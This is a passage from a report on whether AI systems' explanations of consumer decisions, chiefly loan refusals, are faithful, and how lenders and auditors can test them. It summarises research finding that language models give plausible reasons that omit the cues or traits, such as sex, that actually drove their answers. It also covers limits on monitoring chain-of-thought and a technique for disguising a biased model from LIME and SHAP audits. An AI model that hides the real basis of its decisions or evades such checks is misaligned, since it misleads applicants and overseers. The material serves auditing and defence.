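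*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention cues that influenced their answers. Some prompts included worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In others, the user suggested an answer. When these cues pointed to a wrong option, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks, and the models wrote arguments for the wrong option. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers and found only one that mentioned the cue. Both models are long out of date, but other researchers have adopted the design.

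*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length before they answer. It added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, before it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a chain of thought that is long and looks careful isn't more likely to be complete.

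In a loan application, a hint might be a broker's note that calls the applicant "a strong candidate". These results suggest that such a note could influence a model's decision without appearing in the reasons the model gives.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests like these stop working as models improve. Newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases for testing whether they admit to following one. A model that ignores hints could still give false explanations of its ordinary decisions. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's late-2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

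### Unfaithful reasoning without any hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning that nobody had deliberately induced. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" in separate conversations. Some models tended to answer "yes" to both or "no" to both, and gave a plausible argument each time, for example by changing the facts they relied on. The arguments could not have been the real reason for both answers. More likely, something in the wording inclined the model towards one answer before it wrote the argument.

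This happened on 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. The low figure is progress on only one kind of failure. Even if a model always answers factual questions consistently, an applicant's religion can still influence its decision without appearing in its explanation, as often happened with Claude Sonnet 4 in the loan experiment described earlier.

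*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation *incomplete* if it leaves out a factor that affected the decision, and *unsound* if it cites a factor that did not. In its example, a model compared two candidates for a nursing job. One was a 54-year-old man who was highly intelligent and compassionate. The other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. The model favoured the woman by 74% to 26%. If the model cites only her problem-solving when her sex also affected the result, the explanation is incomplete. If only her sex affected the result, the explanation is also unsound.

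Matton, Ness and colleagues measured both problems together in *Walk the Talk?*, also from 2025. They had one language model list the concepts in a question, such as a candidate's age, sex and skills, and rewrite the question with one concept changed. They compared how much each change affected another model's answers with how often that model's explanations cited the concept. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the explanations tended to leave out the influence of traits such as sex. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. The newer models they tested did no better than GPT-3.5.

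### How current models explain financial recommendations

The recent test closest to a consumer decision comes from the US bank BNY. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked models to match each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers, and to name the three facts about the client that had most influenced the choice. Each profile had 18 facts, including age, income, assets and financial goals. They tested three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

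They then checked each fact by changing it to a very different value and recording how often the model picked another adviser. They also blanked out the other 17 facts and recorded how often the model still picked the same adviser. They ran each altered profile three times.

Across all the clients, the facts that models cited most often in their explanations, such as financial goals, age and assets, were mostly the ones that had the most influence. The explanations were much less reliable for individual clients. The agreement between the order of the three cited facts and their measured influence was about 0.35 in both tests, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In about 58% of responses, the model left out at least one fact that had more influence than the weakest fact it cited.

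That 58% probably overstates the problem. It comes from comparing the highest score among 15 uncited facts with the lowest among three cited ones, and with only three runs each, some of those 15 will score highly by luck. The averages still suggest a problem, though. When the researchers changed each of the three cited facts in turn, the model picked another adviser 58% of the time on average. When they did the same with the three most influential uncited facts, it picked another adviser 56% of the time. A client could have received those three uncited facts instead, and they would have described the model's behaviour nearly as well.

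With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose more influential facts. In the test that kept only one fact, it left out a more influential one in 76% of responses with no reasoning, 60% with low reasoning effort, 48% with medium and 40% with high. It did not get steadily better at ordering the facts.

Making the model choose from a fixed list of facts also made its explanations more stable. When it could use its own words, 93% of its stated reasons changed if the researchers asked again, compared with 24% when it had to use the list. Some of those changes were only paraphrases. However, Pawar and colleagues warn that a model can give the same wrong reasons every time. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that their reasons are correct, because pairs of models often cited the same facts about a client whether or not those facts had affected the decision.

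*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with smaller models. It had three of them predict whether borrowers would repay loans, then asked which facts had influenced the predictions. The models' answers diverged from SHAP values calculated from their behaviour. The models also predicted poorly, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.67 where guessing scores 0.5, so even a faithful explanation would often have described a bad decision.

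Comparing the model's reasons with the applicant's file is an easier check that many businesses will be tempted to use, but it doesn't establish whether those reasons reflect how the model reached its decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on language models, checks stated reasons against candidates' CVs and acknowledges this limit. The check would catch a rejection for "no degree" when the CV lists one, but it would accept "limited experience" from a model that had rejected a candidate for her age, as long as her experience was limited.

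### Self-explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues present the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. They argue that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether an employee will soon leave a company or whether someone earns more than $50,000. None of the questions was a credit decision, but the format is close to one.

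Each model answered a question about one person and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer for a second, real person who differed in at most two respects. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers scored the explanations with

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement. The actual gains ran from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Results were similar when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

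Any sensible account of why an employee might leave could help a reader guess the next answer, so this result doesn't yet show that the explanations described how the models made their own decisions. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
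|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations did better than those from other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But the difference was small, since explanations from models with no access to the original calculation achieved about nine-tenths of the gain in each family. Most of the explanations' usefulness therefore came from ordinary reasoning about the question, which any capable model could have supplied.

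The researchers also counted explanations so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. These made up about 15% of explanations from the smallest model and 6% to 9% from the larger commercial ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

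On the income questions, the risk of a misleading explanation rose when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. The researchers suggest that the usual cause is difficulty putting a complicated judgement into words, not an attempt to conceal a bias. Whatever the cause, someone refused a loan gets the wrong reason. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For Gemma 3 27B, for example, perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have given a gain of 91%, compared with 35% from its explanations.

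These results are compatible with the BNY findings, because explanations can be informative on average and still be unreliable for a particular client. A bank can get a rough idea of which factors influence its model's decisions from a thousand self-explanations, but a refused applicant gets only one and can't tell whether it is misleading.

### Training models to describe themselves accurately

If models have some access to how they decide, training might improve their use of it. But a trainer can reward accurate reports only if she knows how the model made its decision.

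In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues solved this by training GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options such as flats, holidays and loans according to random weights, so that the right answer was known. One such weighting might give quiet surroundings twice as much weight as natural light. The training examples contained only choices, not the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each feature counted, their reports matched the weights fairly well. Further training on examples of correct reports made the models' reports more accurate, including for choices on which they had received no special training.

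*Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues, similarly found that a model trained to predict its own answers predicted them better than a second model trained on the same record of the first one's behaviour, even when the second was generally more capable. This worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, also from 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault in its answer. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, it broke an instruction without admitting it 4.4% of the time on average. Rewarding the report separately removes some of the pressure to please the reader. But the report doesn't have to give the reasons for a decision, so a model could truthfully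 report that it followed the lending policy without revealing which fact led it to refuse a loan.

Better self-explanations therefore seem achievable. But a lender can't rely on them yet, because nobody knows how much weight a model actually gives each factor when it reads a real application with bank statements and letters attached. A model that accurately explains its choices between flats may not do the same for credit, so the lender would have to test it on its own lending decisions.

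### Using a chain of thought as the statement of reasons

A lender might prefer to file the model's chain of thought, since the model wrote it before deciding. This makes sense if the model needed the written steps to reach its answer. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper leaves a fairly good record of how she did it, because she could not have done it in her head.

Models depend less and less on written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. The tests were done for *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought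 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability grows as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and they expect it to keep growing.

A language model can probably easily decide whether someone with £820 of monthly debt payments can afford another loan without writing anything down. It may have decided to refuse the loan before writing the first sentence of its reasoning.

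A lender that copies three reasons from the model's text into a notice therefore knows only that the model wrote them. Regulation B and the Court of Justice both require the actual reasons, so the lender still has to change the facts in those reasons and rerun the application to see whether the decision changes.

The model's explanation is still worth reading. If the model writes that an applicant's surname suggests she may move abroad, the lender has good reason to suspend the system and investigate. But the lender learns very little about whether surnames matter from explanations that never mention them.

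## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The deployer, or an outsider checking its work, can tell whether a refusal notice is faithful only by running the decision system on altered applications and comparing the results with the stated reasons. Different tests can give opposite results for the same notice, and a dishonest deployer can build a system that defeats some of them.

### A test in five steps

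Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debts.

1. *State what the notice claims.* It could mean that lower debts would have got her the loan, or that her debts were enough for a refusal whatever else was in her file.
2. *Choose comparisons that bear on the claim.* To find out whether lower debts would have helped, the tester lowers her debts and leaves everything else alone. To find out whether her debts were enough, the tester keeps them and gives everything else acceptable values.
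3. *Decide how to combine the results, and set a pass mark.* If the system's answers vary, the tester might require at least 25 approvals in 30 runs with lower debts.
4. *Run the system.* The tester uses the version that made the decision, and starts with the original application to check that the system still refuses it.
5. *Combine the results and compare them with the pass mark.*

Testers have to set the pass mark before they see the results, because almost any result can look acceptable if they choose the standard afterwards. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested a training method meant to reduce bias in a model that predicts alleged human rights violations. They decided beforehand that the gap between demographic groups had to shrink by at least 0.05 to count as a meaningful improvement.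 The method did not reduce the gap, but in all five training runs it made the model's explanations score worse on one measure of faithfulness. A change in explanation scores is therefore no evidence that a model has become fairer or less fair.

If a language model turns attributions into prose, the lender should first compare the two. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a borrower with a 94% predicted risk of default. The generated text gave the borrower's age, income and plan to spend the loan on a venture as reasons for the high risk, although the attributions showed that all three lowered it. The text omitted the size of the loan, which was equal to a year's income and had almost three times the impact of any other factor. One case doesn't show how common such errors are, but a simple program could catch them.

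### Three measures of faithfulness

Let *s(x)* be the system's score for application *x*, where a higher score means stronger support for refusal, and let *R* be the set of factors that the notice names. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures from earlier research. Two of them test a list of reasons:

sufficiency = *s(x)* − *s(x* with only *R* kept*)*

comprehensiveness = *s(x)* − *s(x* with *R* removed*)*

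The tester can delete words from a text, but usually replaces the values in a loan application with those of a reference profile. A low sufficiency figure is good because it means the named factors alone produce nearly the same score. A high comprehensiveness figure is also good, because it means the score drops without those factors.

*Infidelity* tests attributions instead of a list:

infidelity = average of [ Σ φₖ*I*ₖ − ( *s(x)* − *s(x − I)* ) ]²

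Here φₖ is the attribution of factor *k*, and *I*ₖ is the amount by which the tester lowers that factor. The sum is the change in score that the attributions predict, and the part in round brackets is the actual change. The tester averages the squared difference between the two over many alterations, and a lower average means a more faithful explanation.

These measures can conflict even for a simple system. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has high debts or a past default, and an applicant has both. Each factor is coded 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is acceptable, and the score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

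| Explanation | Attributions (debts, default) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Infidelity, changing one factor at a time (low is good) | Infidelity, also changing both together (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Debts and default | ½, ½ | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

A notice that names only her debts gets a perfect score for sufficiency, because high debts alone lead to a refusal. It gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, because the lender would still refuse her for the default even if her debts were acceptable. The family in Arunkumar V's public housing example was in the same position.

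Under the infidelity measure, the best explanation depends on which alterations the tester chooses. If the tester alters one factor at a time, the score never changes, so the best explanation is that neither factor had any effect. If the tester also alters both together, and gives the three alterations equal weight, the explanation that gives debts and default equal shares does better than either of the others. The system, the applicant and the formula are the same in both columns.

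Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts extend beyond either-or rules. They construct a model with four inputs, and three explanations of one of its outputs. Each explanation ranks first on a different measure.

### Choosing a measure

Shanklin and colleagues break any test of this kind into three choices: which *comparisons* to make, how to judge each result (*assessment*), and how to combine those judgments into one number (*aggregation*).

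| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named factors | Does the score stay high? | None needed, as there is one result |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named factors | Does the score fall? | None needed, as there is one result |
| Infidelity | Many alterations, drawn from a chosen distribution | Does the predicted change match the real one? | Average |

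They rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. In their view, the measures disagree because they test different claims, not because some of them measure the same thing poorly.

They argue that the deployer should justify its choice of test by the explanation's form, purpose and governing rules. One purpose of US credit notices is to help people correct errors, which is a reason to test whether the decision depended on the named factors. In the either-or example, a notice that names only the debts would not prompt the applicant to check whether the default is hers. Regulation B also forbids the lender from leaving out a principal reason.

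The framework doesn't specify which measure a lender should use. For credit notices, Shanklin and colleagues examine only the comparisons and leave the assessment and aggregation to future work. A sensible approach is to calculate both sufficiency and comprehensiveness and limit the number of reasons, because a notice could otherwise get perfect scores on both by listing every factor in the model.

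### Are the measures too unreliable to use?

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, conclude that current measures of fidelity are not reliable enough for real use. They tested four measures on decision trees that estimated a number from the shapes in a simple picture. Anyone can read from a decision tree which inputs led to a result. They treated the explanations taken from the trees as exact, so a good measure should have given them perfect scores.

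| Measure | Perfect result | Plain black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame much of the problem on the way the tests blank out parts of a picture. This creates pictures unlike any in the training data, especially when the background has a texture.

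Shanklin and colleagues trace this conclusion to a gap in earlier research, which documented that measures disagree but did not explain what would justify choosing one for a given use. They argue that disagreement is to be expected, and that a test can still give a definite result once the tester has specified the claim being tested. This explains some of the poor marks. The explanations listed the pixels that the tree had checked, weighted by how useful each check had been in training. The two measures with "faithfulness" in their names test roughly whether blanking out a pixel changes the output in proportion to its weight, which is not what those weights represent. But specifying the claim doesn't make blanked-out pictures any more natural as inputs, so the objection to them still applies.

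Testers can also check the faithfulness measures themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes grading a measure by the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), sufficiency and comprehensiveness performed best when random explanations were used as the unfaithful ones. This is an easy test, because a rationalisation usually sounds much more like the truth than a random list of factors does.

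A lender can check a faithfulness test more strictly by trying it on a plain points table, where the lender knows the true reasons for each decision. It can write some correct notices and some plausible but false ones, such as notices that cite an applicant's high debts when she lost the most points for a default. If the test can't tell them apart, the lender shouldn't trust it on a more complicated model.

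### Altering a fact

The usual test for a language model is to change one fact, run the model again, and check whether the decision and the explanation change together. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes an early version. A program inserts words into the input until the model changes its answer, and the new explanation fails if it mentions none of those words.

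An early test of faithfulness, which adds words to the input and checks whether the explanation mentions them, can fail a faithful explanation. Suppose adding "recently divorced" to an application turns an approval into a refusal, and the model's explanation is that the household has only one income. The added words may have made the model give more weight to income. The explanation would then be right, but the test would count it as unfaithful. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) adds that the test looks only for the inserted words, so it can miss an explanation that makes the same point in other words.

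Another test builds a new input from the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer, much as sufficiency does for a list of factors. Tests of written explanations disagree with each other as much as numerical measures do. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests gave opposite results on an average of 48% of about 310 common-sense questions across four models.

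Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests don't suit self-explanations at all. One reason they give is that asking a model to explain itself may change its answer. A tester can partly address this by using the deployer's exact prompt, including any request for reasons, in every run.

### Chance and unnatural inputs

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so a single comparison is almost useless for testing whether a change affected the answer. The shop's agent in the earlier example refused the same refund 70% of the time. If a tester ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect, the two answers would still differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

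In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran each version of a prompt 30 times. In one case, a model was asked to explain some computer code, and in 26 of 30 runs it misstated the range of numbers a function could return. When the researchers replaced the function's input names, "max" and "min", with neutral ones, the model made the mistake in only one of 30 runs, so the original names evidently caused the mistake.

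They counted a change as having an effect if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by at most 15. They excluded the cases in between. The wide gap is sensible. If a model refuses half the time and a change has no effect, two sets of 30 runs will still differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but almost never by 50. A lender can't exclude the cases in between, because each involves an applicant who was refused, but it can run the model more times on each one.

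More runs don't help if the altered application is implausible. Raising a part-time cleaner's salary to £90,000 only tests how the model handles an unrealistic file. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method of altering facts to breast cancer patients' records, it produced medically inconsistent records, so they compared real cases that differed in one or two facts instead. Real cases don't contain impossible combinations of facts, but if two applicants differ in both income and job, comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. An applicant with an unusual file may also have no close match.

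### Predicting new decisions

The prediction test described earlier checks whether an explanation helps a reader guess the system's other decisions. The readers can be people instead of language models, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a version with both.

The new case has to be close to the old one. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model's output states that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. Asking a reader to predict whether the model would rate a pea as heavy as a dollar bill would mostly test whether the reader knows what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

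In lending, if a notice cites an "unstable job" and readers can't guess how the system would treat a freelancer with two long contracts, the notice is vague. But correct guesses don't prove that a notice is faithful. Explanations borrowed from other models helped readers nearly as much as a model's own did, so a sensible rationalisation can do well on this test. The test is better for checking a batch of explanations than for checking one person's refusal. For a single refusal, changing the facts gives more direct evidence.

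### How many notices to check

Suppose a lender sent 40,000 refusal notices last year, and an auditor tests a random sample of 400. The auditor decides beforehand to pass the lender only if the sample gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 40,000 notices are unfaithful.

With 400 notices, that allows at most 12 failures, or 3%. If the true failure rate were 5%, the auditor would expect 20 failures and find 12 or fewer in only about 3.6% of samples. Allowing 13 would raise that figure to about 6%, which is too high.

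If 24 notices fail, the failure rate in the sample is 6%, and the true rate is probably between 4% and 9%. The lender doesn't pass, although the auditor hasn't shown that the true rate is above 5%. Even a fairly good lender, with a true rate of 3%, would pass only about 58% of the time, but it would almost always pass with a sample of 1,600.

Errors in the test also count against the lender. If the test wrongly fails 2% of faithful notices, the auditor should expect about eight false failures in 400, which would use up most of the allowance. With a language model, checking three reasons for each notice with 30 runs per reason, plus 30 runs of the original application, would take 48,000 runs for the whole sample.

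A random sample can also miss the most important failures, because it will contain few of the unusual refusals where rationalisations are most likely. If the sample contains only 20 refusals based on data that the applicant disputes, and all 20 notices pass, the true failure rate in that group could still be as high as 14%. The auditor should therefore draw a larger sample of disputed and unusual cases, and report its results separately.

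### Making a biased model look harmless

So far the deployer has been honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest one could hide discrimination from two of the most popular explanation methods. Both methods run the model on altered copies of an application, and many of those copies don't look like real applications. A model can learn to tell the difference:

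*e(x)* = *f(x)* if *x* looks like a real application, and *ψ(x)* otherwise

Here *f* is the biased model and *ψ* is a harmless one. Real applicants get decisions from *f*, while the explanation method mostly receives outputs from *ψ*. In one experiment using data on 1,000 German loan applicants, *f* decided only by gender and *ψ* used loan payments as a share of income. Slack and colleagues found that the explanations could make models like this look unbiased. The experiment shows that this deception is possible, but not that any lender uses it.

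The same trick could defeat a sufficiency test, which may replace nearly all of an applicant's data at once. It would probably fail against a simpler test, in which an auditor takes a real application and changes only the gender. The altered application still looks real, so the model would probably use *f* and reveal the bias.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) offers a defence that detects when a model behaves differently on altered copies than on similar real data, and then recovers the factors that actually matter to the decisions. The defence worked better for SHAP than for LIME, because SHAP's altered copies are more realistic. The paper states that the defence fixes only one weakness of such methods.

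### What outsiders can verify

A refused applicant has no access to the model, and the lender chooses what to tell her. In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020), Le Merrer and Trédan compared this to a nightclub bouncer who turns a visitor away because of the visitor's race but blames the visitor's shoes. The visitor can't prove otherwise. They showed that a remote service can likewise give a single explanation that hides a discriminatory reason. Someone who collects several explanations can look for contradictions, such as a customer who got in wearing the same shoes, but the chance of finding one is low in practical settings.

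In *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* (2022), Bordt and colleagues point out that the firm and the consumer often have opposing interests, and that explanation methods leave the firm many choices. A lender can try different methods, settings and reference profiles until it gets a reason that is hard to contest. It may not have to lie, because every calculation could be correct, as in the earlier example where two permissible benchmarks gave an applicant entirely different main reasons.

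How much an outsider can check depends on access.

| Who is checking | What they have | What they can check | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | One notice and her own data | Whether the stated facts are true | Whether those facts led to the refusal |
| A consumer group | Notices and data from many people | Whether similar cases got contradictory reasons | Whether differences they can't see explain the contradictions |
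| An auditor who can submit test applications | The system's answers | Whether changing a fact changes the result | Whether real customers get the same model |
| An auditor with the records and the original model | Everything needed to replay a decision | Whether the stated reasons match that decision | Whether the records are genuine and complete |

An auditor should choose the cases, because a lender that chooses them can leave out the unfavorable ones. The auditor should also replay some decisions unchanged and compare the results with the logged outputs, which would help catch a lender that swapped in a different model to pass the audit. EU data protection authorities can demand the access these tests require, but a consumer group usually can't.

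Access to a language model's internal calculations may help an auditor less than expected. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong language model three tools for reading another model's internal activity and asked it to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter that model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. An auditor would learn more from being allowed to change the prompt and run the model.

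### Cryptographic proofs

Lenders often refuse access to their models because the models are confidential. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an applicant to verify where an explanation came from without seeing the model. The lender first publishes a *commitment*, a digital seal that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, the lender then sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the recipient verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. The proof shows that the sealed model produced the explanation and that the lender ran the explanation method correctly.

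The method is a version of LIME, which relies on randomly altered copies of the application. To stop the lender from picking copies that give a convenient answer, the lender and the applicant each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the copies. In tests on small neural networks with 14 to 23 inputs, the lender took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant's computer could check it in about an eighth of a second. The tests did not cover models with hundreds of inputs, which would be harder.

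The proof would stop a lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from adjusting the settings for a particular applicant. But it shows only that the lender ran LIME correctly, not that LIME gave the right reasons. In FinRegLab's tests on complex credit models, LIME did little better than picking reasons at random. The proof also cannot show that the data was right, so an applicant refused because of a stranger's default could still receive a valid proof.

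Yadav and colleagues also admit that a lender could train a biased model to give innocent explanations and then seal that model. To prevent this, the lender would also have to prove how it trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, a type of model common in credit scoring. The proof shows that the sealed model came from a particular sealed dataset through an agreed training procedure, without revealing the data or the model. An auditor would still have to examine the dataset to find out whether the past decisions in it were discriminatory.

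## Writing the notice the consumer receives

Once a deployer has worked out and tested the reasons for a decision, it has to put them into a letter or email that the consumer can understand. Accurate reasons can become inaccurate when someone shortens them, picks the nearest phrase from a list or asks a language model to make them read better.

### One refusal, three notices

Suppose the woman who applied for £8,000 scored 548, and the lender approves people who score at least 620. The stranger's default lowered her score by 90 points, her recent move by 25 and her debts by 12. When the lender reran her application without the default, she scored 638.

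A generic notice might read:

> We could not approve your application because it did not meet our internal lending policy.

This is true of every refusal the lender makes. She can complain, but she has no idea which facts to check.

A plausible but unfaithful notice might read:

> We refused your application because your existing debts are too high for your income.

This one gives her something to do, but it is the wrong thing, because clearing her debts would raise her score only to 560.

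A faithful and specific notice takes more space:

> On 3 March we refused your application for an £8,000 loan. Our software scored your application and made the decision, and no member of staff looked at it. You scored 548 and needed 620. There were two main reasons. The credit file we got from Example Credit Bureau on 3 March lists an unpaid debt of £640 to Example Mobile, dated June 2025, which lowered your score by 90 points. Your application form shows that you have lived at your address for three months, which lowered your score by 25 points. Without the debt, you would have scored 638 and we would have approved the loan. Our criteria may change before you next apply. If the debt is not yours, please tell us and Example Credit Bureau. You can also ask a trained member of staff to review our decision. Contact details for us and the bureau are below.

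The consumer has never had an account with Example Mobile, so she knows what to dispute and with whom. A lender that wants to keep its points table secret could leave the points out of the notice.

### What the notice needs

| Part | What to tell the consumer | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | What the business refused or changed, and when | The log of the action taken |
| The system's part | Whether software decided alone, and what any employee did | Records of the employee's work on the case |
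| Principal reasons | The factors that mattered most, including any rule that was enough for a refusal | The results of the faithfulness tests |
| Data and source | The value behind each reason, and who supplied it | The logged inputs |
| What would change the result | A change that the business has tested, or a statement that no change would help | A rerun of the whole decision process |
| Correction and review | How to dispute a fact, and how to reach someone who can change the decision | Whether the link or phone number works |

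No single law described earlier clearly requires all six parts in every notice, but each gives the consumer something she can use.

A notice can easily misstate the automated system's role in the decision. For example, "Our team carefully considered your application" is false if nobody opened it. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for the Austrian consumer ministry, advises businesses to report whether a person could have corrected the system's output and whether anyone did. It also advises them to explain preliminary decisions that shaped the final one, such as putting a customer in a market segment.

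A notice should give the facts behind a score as well as the score. In Colorado, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, consumers can correct inaccurate personal data but not predictions or scores. A notice that cites only "your risk score of 82" therefore doesn't identify any data the consumer could correct.

Figures also help the consumer check the reason given. In one model notice in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, an organisation tells an applicant for help with closing costs that her income is above the programme limit of $75,000. She can compare that limit with her payslips, which she could not do if the notice gave only the reason "your income did not meet our criteria".

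### When the deployer is unsure

A lender usually knows what a credit file lists, but not whether the file is right. The faithful notice above therefore describes the debt as one that "your credit file lists", not as one she failed to pay. That wording is more accurate and gives her a reason to check the file.

A notice should distinguish missing information from unfavorable information. If the software refused a tenant because it found no rental history, giving "poor rental history" as the reason would be false. The August draft would have required the deployer to tell the tenant that it had incomplete information and what else it needed.

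Sometimes the tests identify two important factors, but which one ranks higher depends on the reference profile. The notice can then read, "Your card balances and your late payments both counted heavily against you. We cannot say which counted more." If the system gives different answers to the same request, the notice can include roughly how often the system refused, as in the refund example earlier.

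Hedged wording can also hide the reason for a decision. The statement "Factors that may have affected your application include income, debts and credit history" is true whatever the actual reason was, so nobody can test it.

If the deployer can't establish the reason at all, it should admit that instead of guessing:

> Our software rejected your claim on 3 March. We have not been able to find out why. We have withdrawn that decision, and a claims handler will review your claim from the start by 20 March.

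An admission without a new decision would neither help the consumer nor satisfy Regulation B. When the claims handler decides, she should record her own reasons and not present them as the reasons for the software's decision.

### How accuracy gets lost

The table shows four ways in which a tested reason can turn into a misleading sentence.

| Problem | What the tests found | What the notice says | Check |
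|---|---|---|---|
| Vague category | A default dated June 2025 lowered her score | "Credit history" | Give a colleague the notice and her file, and see whether they can find the entry |
| Merged factors | Her card balances counted against her, but her income helped | "Your income and outgoings" | List the inputs behind the phrase and confirm that each one counted against her |
| No matching phrase | She had lived at her address for only three months | "Length of employment", the nearest phrase on the list | Match every input to a phrase in advance, and hold the notice if a principal reason has none |
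| Smoothed or added reasons | Removing the default alone would have reversed the refusal | "Several factors, including your credit history and debts" | Compare the text with the tested reasons, looking for both omissions and additions |

Grouping related inputs can be the right way to rank them, as the Wells Fargo researchers showed, but the notice doesn't have to use the group's name. If "late payments" ranks highest, the lender can look up which payments were late and list them in the notice.

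Standard lists of reasons are convenient because lawyers need to approve each phrase only once. But staff or software may always use a listed phrase that roughly fits instead of adding the actual reason. A lender can check for this by counting how often it uses each phrase. If a new model relies on rent payments but no notice has ever mentioned rent, the list is probably out of date.

### Using a language model as the drafter

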